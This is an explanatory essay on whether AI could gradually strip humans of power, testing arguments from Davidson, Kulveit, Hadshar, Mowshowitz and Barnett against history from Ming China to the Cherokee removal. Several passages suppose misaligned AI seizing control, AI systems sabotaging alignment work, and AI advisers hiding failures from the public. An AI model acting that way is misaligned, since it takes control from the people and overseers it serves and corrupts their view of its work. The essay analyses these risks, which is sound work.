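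AI could also help citizens act faster. Page suggests people could use AI agents to check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's past statements almost immediately. Hadshar thinks AI tools might allow a majority to organise faster than ever, although the same tools could help people plan a coup. Better organisation would help most while people still had votes, work or money to withhold.

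### Would rival states let one another slow down?

AI differs from oil because a state that automates its army and economy may pressure its neighbours to do the same, whereas Norway's oil did not force Sweden to stop taxing its citizens.

The strength of the pressure depends on how much a country loses by being cautious. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 8 per cent because it keeps people in charge of important decisions. After twenty years, the second will be about 31 per cent smaller. Many countries have lived safely beside larger neighbours. But if human approval took an hour and an automated attack took a minute, a cautious state might not last twenty years.

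Davidson thinks the leading states and companies could probably agree to hold back, because there are only a few of them, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach an agreement and keep it.

A small model shows when this would work. Suppose two states agree to limit automation. Each gains 3 a year if both keep the agreement and 1 if both automate without limits. A state that breaks the agreement gains 5 in the first year, after which both automate. Let *d* be the value a state puts on next year's gains compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and breaking it is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is worth more if *d* is above 0.5, so even a fairly impatient government would keep it.

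If a one-year lead makes a state dominant for good, breaking the agreement brings 5 every year. That is worth 5/(1 − *d*), which is always more than 3/(1 − *d*). Patience no longer helps, because the other side never gets a chance to retaliate.

An agreement would then depend on catching cheats early. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to limit their missiles in 1972 partly because each could count the other's launchers from space. Large data centres are visible from space too, but satellite images don't show whether the computers inside are running a hospital or an army.

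### Who would end up in control?

The comparison with history is weakest for misaligned AI, which pursues aims that its makers or users don't want. Oil has no aims. Officials and soldiers do, but they need food and safety like everyone else, and their families live under the laws they enforce. If misaligned AI systems did their work, replacing the government might change nothing.

Davidson argues that nearly all the danger in gradual disempowerment comes from misaligned AI or from a small group of people who control AI. If AI does what people want, some people must be giving it instructions. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading countries and companies, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing that control. Davidson finds it hard to see why they would let that happen, and guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely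 as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

AI might also be only slightly misaligned, never seeking power but not fully serving people either. Davidson thinks this might not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on the problem and would probably either make progress or sabotage the work. If they sabotaged it, this would be an ordinary case of AI seeking power.

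Kulveit replied that a government's AI systems would serve the institution, not the people nominally in charge of it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the Middle Ages, but the king has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Kulveit thinks presidents and chief executives already serve their organisations as much as they direct them. If the US government's AI obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship, but if it obeyed the state in general, officials might end up just approving whatever it decided.

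Government AI could instead obey the law, and an elected parliament could change the law, which is roughly how a civil service is supposed to work. Davidson also asks why leaders wouldn't foresee the problem and change the AI's goals.

The example of English kings only partly supports Kulveit's argument. They lost much of their power through a civil war, the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the overthrow of James II in 1688. But some of it lapsed through disuse. No monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, and after three centuries it would be very hard for one to start again.

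Niu (2026) describes how a ruler in imperial China could keep formal authority while losing the ability to govern to administrators. This "chancellorization", as Niu calls it, happens because rulers can't check everything their administrators do. AI advisers could have the same effect. They could also make failures less visible to the public without making them less likely, which would leave people with less to protest about.

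The Ming dynasty shows how hard this can be to reverse. Its first emperor abolished the office of chancellor in 1380, after executing the man who held it, and ran the government himself. In little more than a week in 1384, he received 1,660 documents covering 3,391 matters. He had won back his power but could not do all the work, and within about fifty years a group of secretaries was drafting the emperor's decisions again. A minister who switched off a government's AI advisers might also be unable to do all the work.

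Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is more pessimistic than Kulveit. He argues that even if AI serves its users and developers, people will voluntarily keep giving it more power until it controls the future, and that humans will probably not survive long afterwards.

Davidson has the stronger case on whether everyone would lose power, because the people at the top would have the most to lose and the best chance of preventing it. But their keeping power might not help anyone else, and Davidson agrees that competition could disempower most people even if nobody set out to seize power.

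The chances of recovery depend partly on whether a small group still holds power or no human does. A small ruling group can quarrel, make mistakes and die, as past ruling groups have, so the historical record would still be some guide. If institutions ran themselves and no human was really in charge, recovery could not begin with insiders deserting a leader or with a leader's death.

### Could elections survive and stop mattering?

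Qureshi doubted that Americans would ever give up political rights that earlier generations had fought hard to win. Hadshar replied that they might not have to. In Hadshar's scenario, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from big technology companies' AI systems, which are biased towards candidates who approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete by promising larger state payments. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

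This would be relative disempowerment, and the usual measures might not detect it. Turnout could be high, votes could be counted honestly and governments could even change hands. A more useful measure would be whether a change of government still changed policy on matters the oligarchs cared about.

The scenario requires every serious party to depend on companies with similar interests. Otherwise one party could campaign against the companies, as Hungary's opposition did against a government that controlled most of the media. Such a campaign would be harder if voters depended on state payments, because they might fear that an attack on the companies would put their income at risk. Hadshar does not expect anything this extreme from today's AI, and would not be very worried if progress stopped now.

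### Did losing power hurt the aristocracy?

Losing power need not make people poor or unsafe. In a January 2025 comment on an online post by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett pointed out that European aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution without necessarily becoming worse off, while most other people gained. Barnett thinks humans could likewise live well on their property, as retired people do now, while AI systems became more powerful and the law protected both groups. Barnett also thinks this could be a good outcome, partly because the AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

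Britain fits this account well. In the 1870s, about 7,000 people owned roughly four fifths of the country's land. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws, and the top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent in 1949. Many families sold land or a country house, but few became destitute. The aristocracy and gentry have never regained their political power, but according to the campaigner Guy Shrubsole, they still owned about 30 per cent of England in 2019.

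Aristocrats elsewhere were less fortunate. The Bolsheviks seized Russian estates without compensation in 1917, and many nobles fled or died. In France, revolutionaries executed more than a thousand nobles and confiscated the land of many who left. French nobles regained much of their influence after 1815, and in 1825 the government compensated them for their lost land. But another revolution in 1830 ended their dominance.

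Barnett's explanation is that law and property protect the weak. But Russian nobles also had legal property rights until a new government cancelled those rights. British aristocrats probably did better because the people who replaced them were property owners too. A factory owner who wanted the courts to protect his mill had good reason to let them protect a duke's estate. The two groups also married each other. When the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt in 1895, her family gave him railway shares worth $2.5 million. The aristocracy also gave up power slowly, so it had time to bargain.

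Property rights could help people in a world run by AI. AI systems or their owners would benefit from reliable property rights if they traded with one another, and applying the same rules to everyone might be simplest. Supporting people could also become cheap. If output grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, a tenth of it would be enough to give everyone today's average income.

Ian Turner, who replied to Barnett, asked what people would have to offer in trade if machines did nearly everything better. Turner also expected AI systems to manage capital better than people and eventually own all of it. That could take a long time. If AI systems began with 1 per cent of all capital and earned 10 per cent a year, while people earned 7 per cent and both reinvested all their returns, the AI systems would own half after about 166 years. People would be far richer by then. If the AI systems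 earned 20 per cent instead, they would own half after about 40 years.

The Cherokee are a more worrying precedent than the aristocracy. In the early nineteenth century they had a written constitution and treaties with the United States, but settlers in Georgia wanted their land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In 1838 American soldiers began driving about 16,000 Cherokee from their homes, and around 4,000 of them died.

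The settlers had working property rights and courts, but they did not need the Cherokee's labour and had little to fear from breaking the treaties. British aristocrats kept their estates partly because taking them would have alarmed every other property owner. People living among much more powerful AI systems would be safer if an attack on their property also threatened the owners of those systems, and in much greater danger if the law treated them as a separate group and somebody wanted their land for data centres or solar panels.
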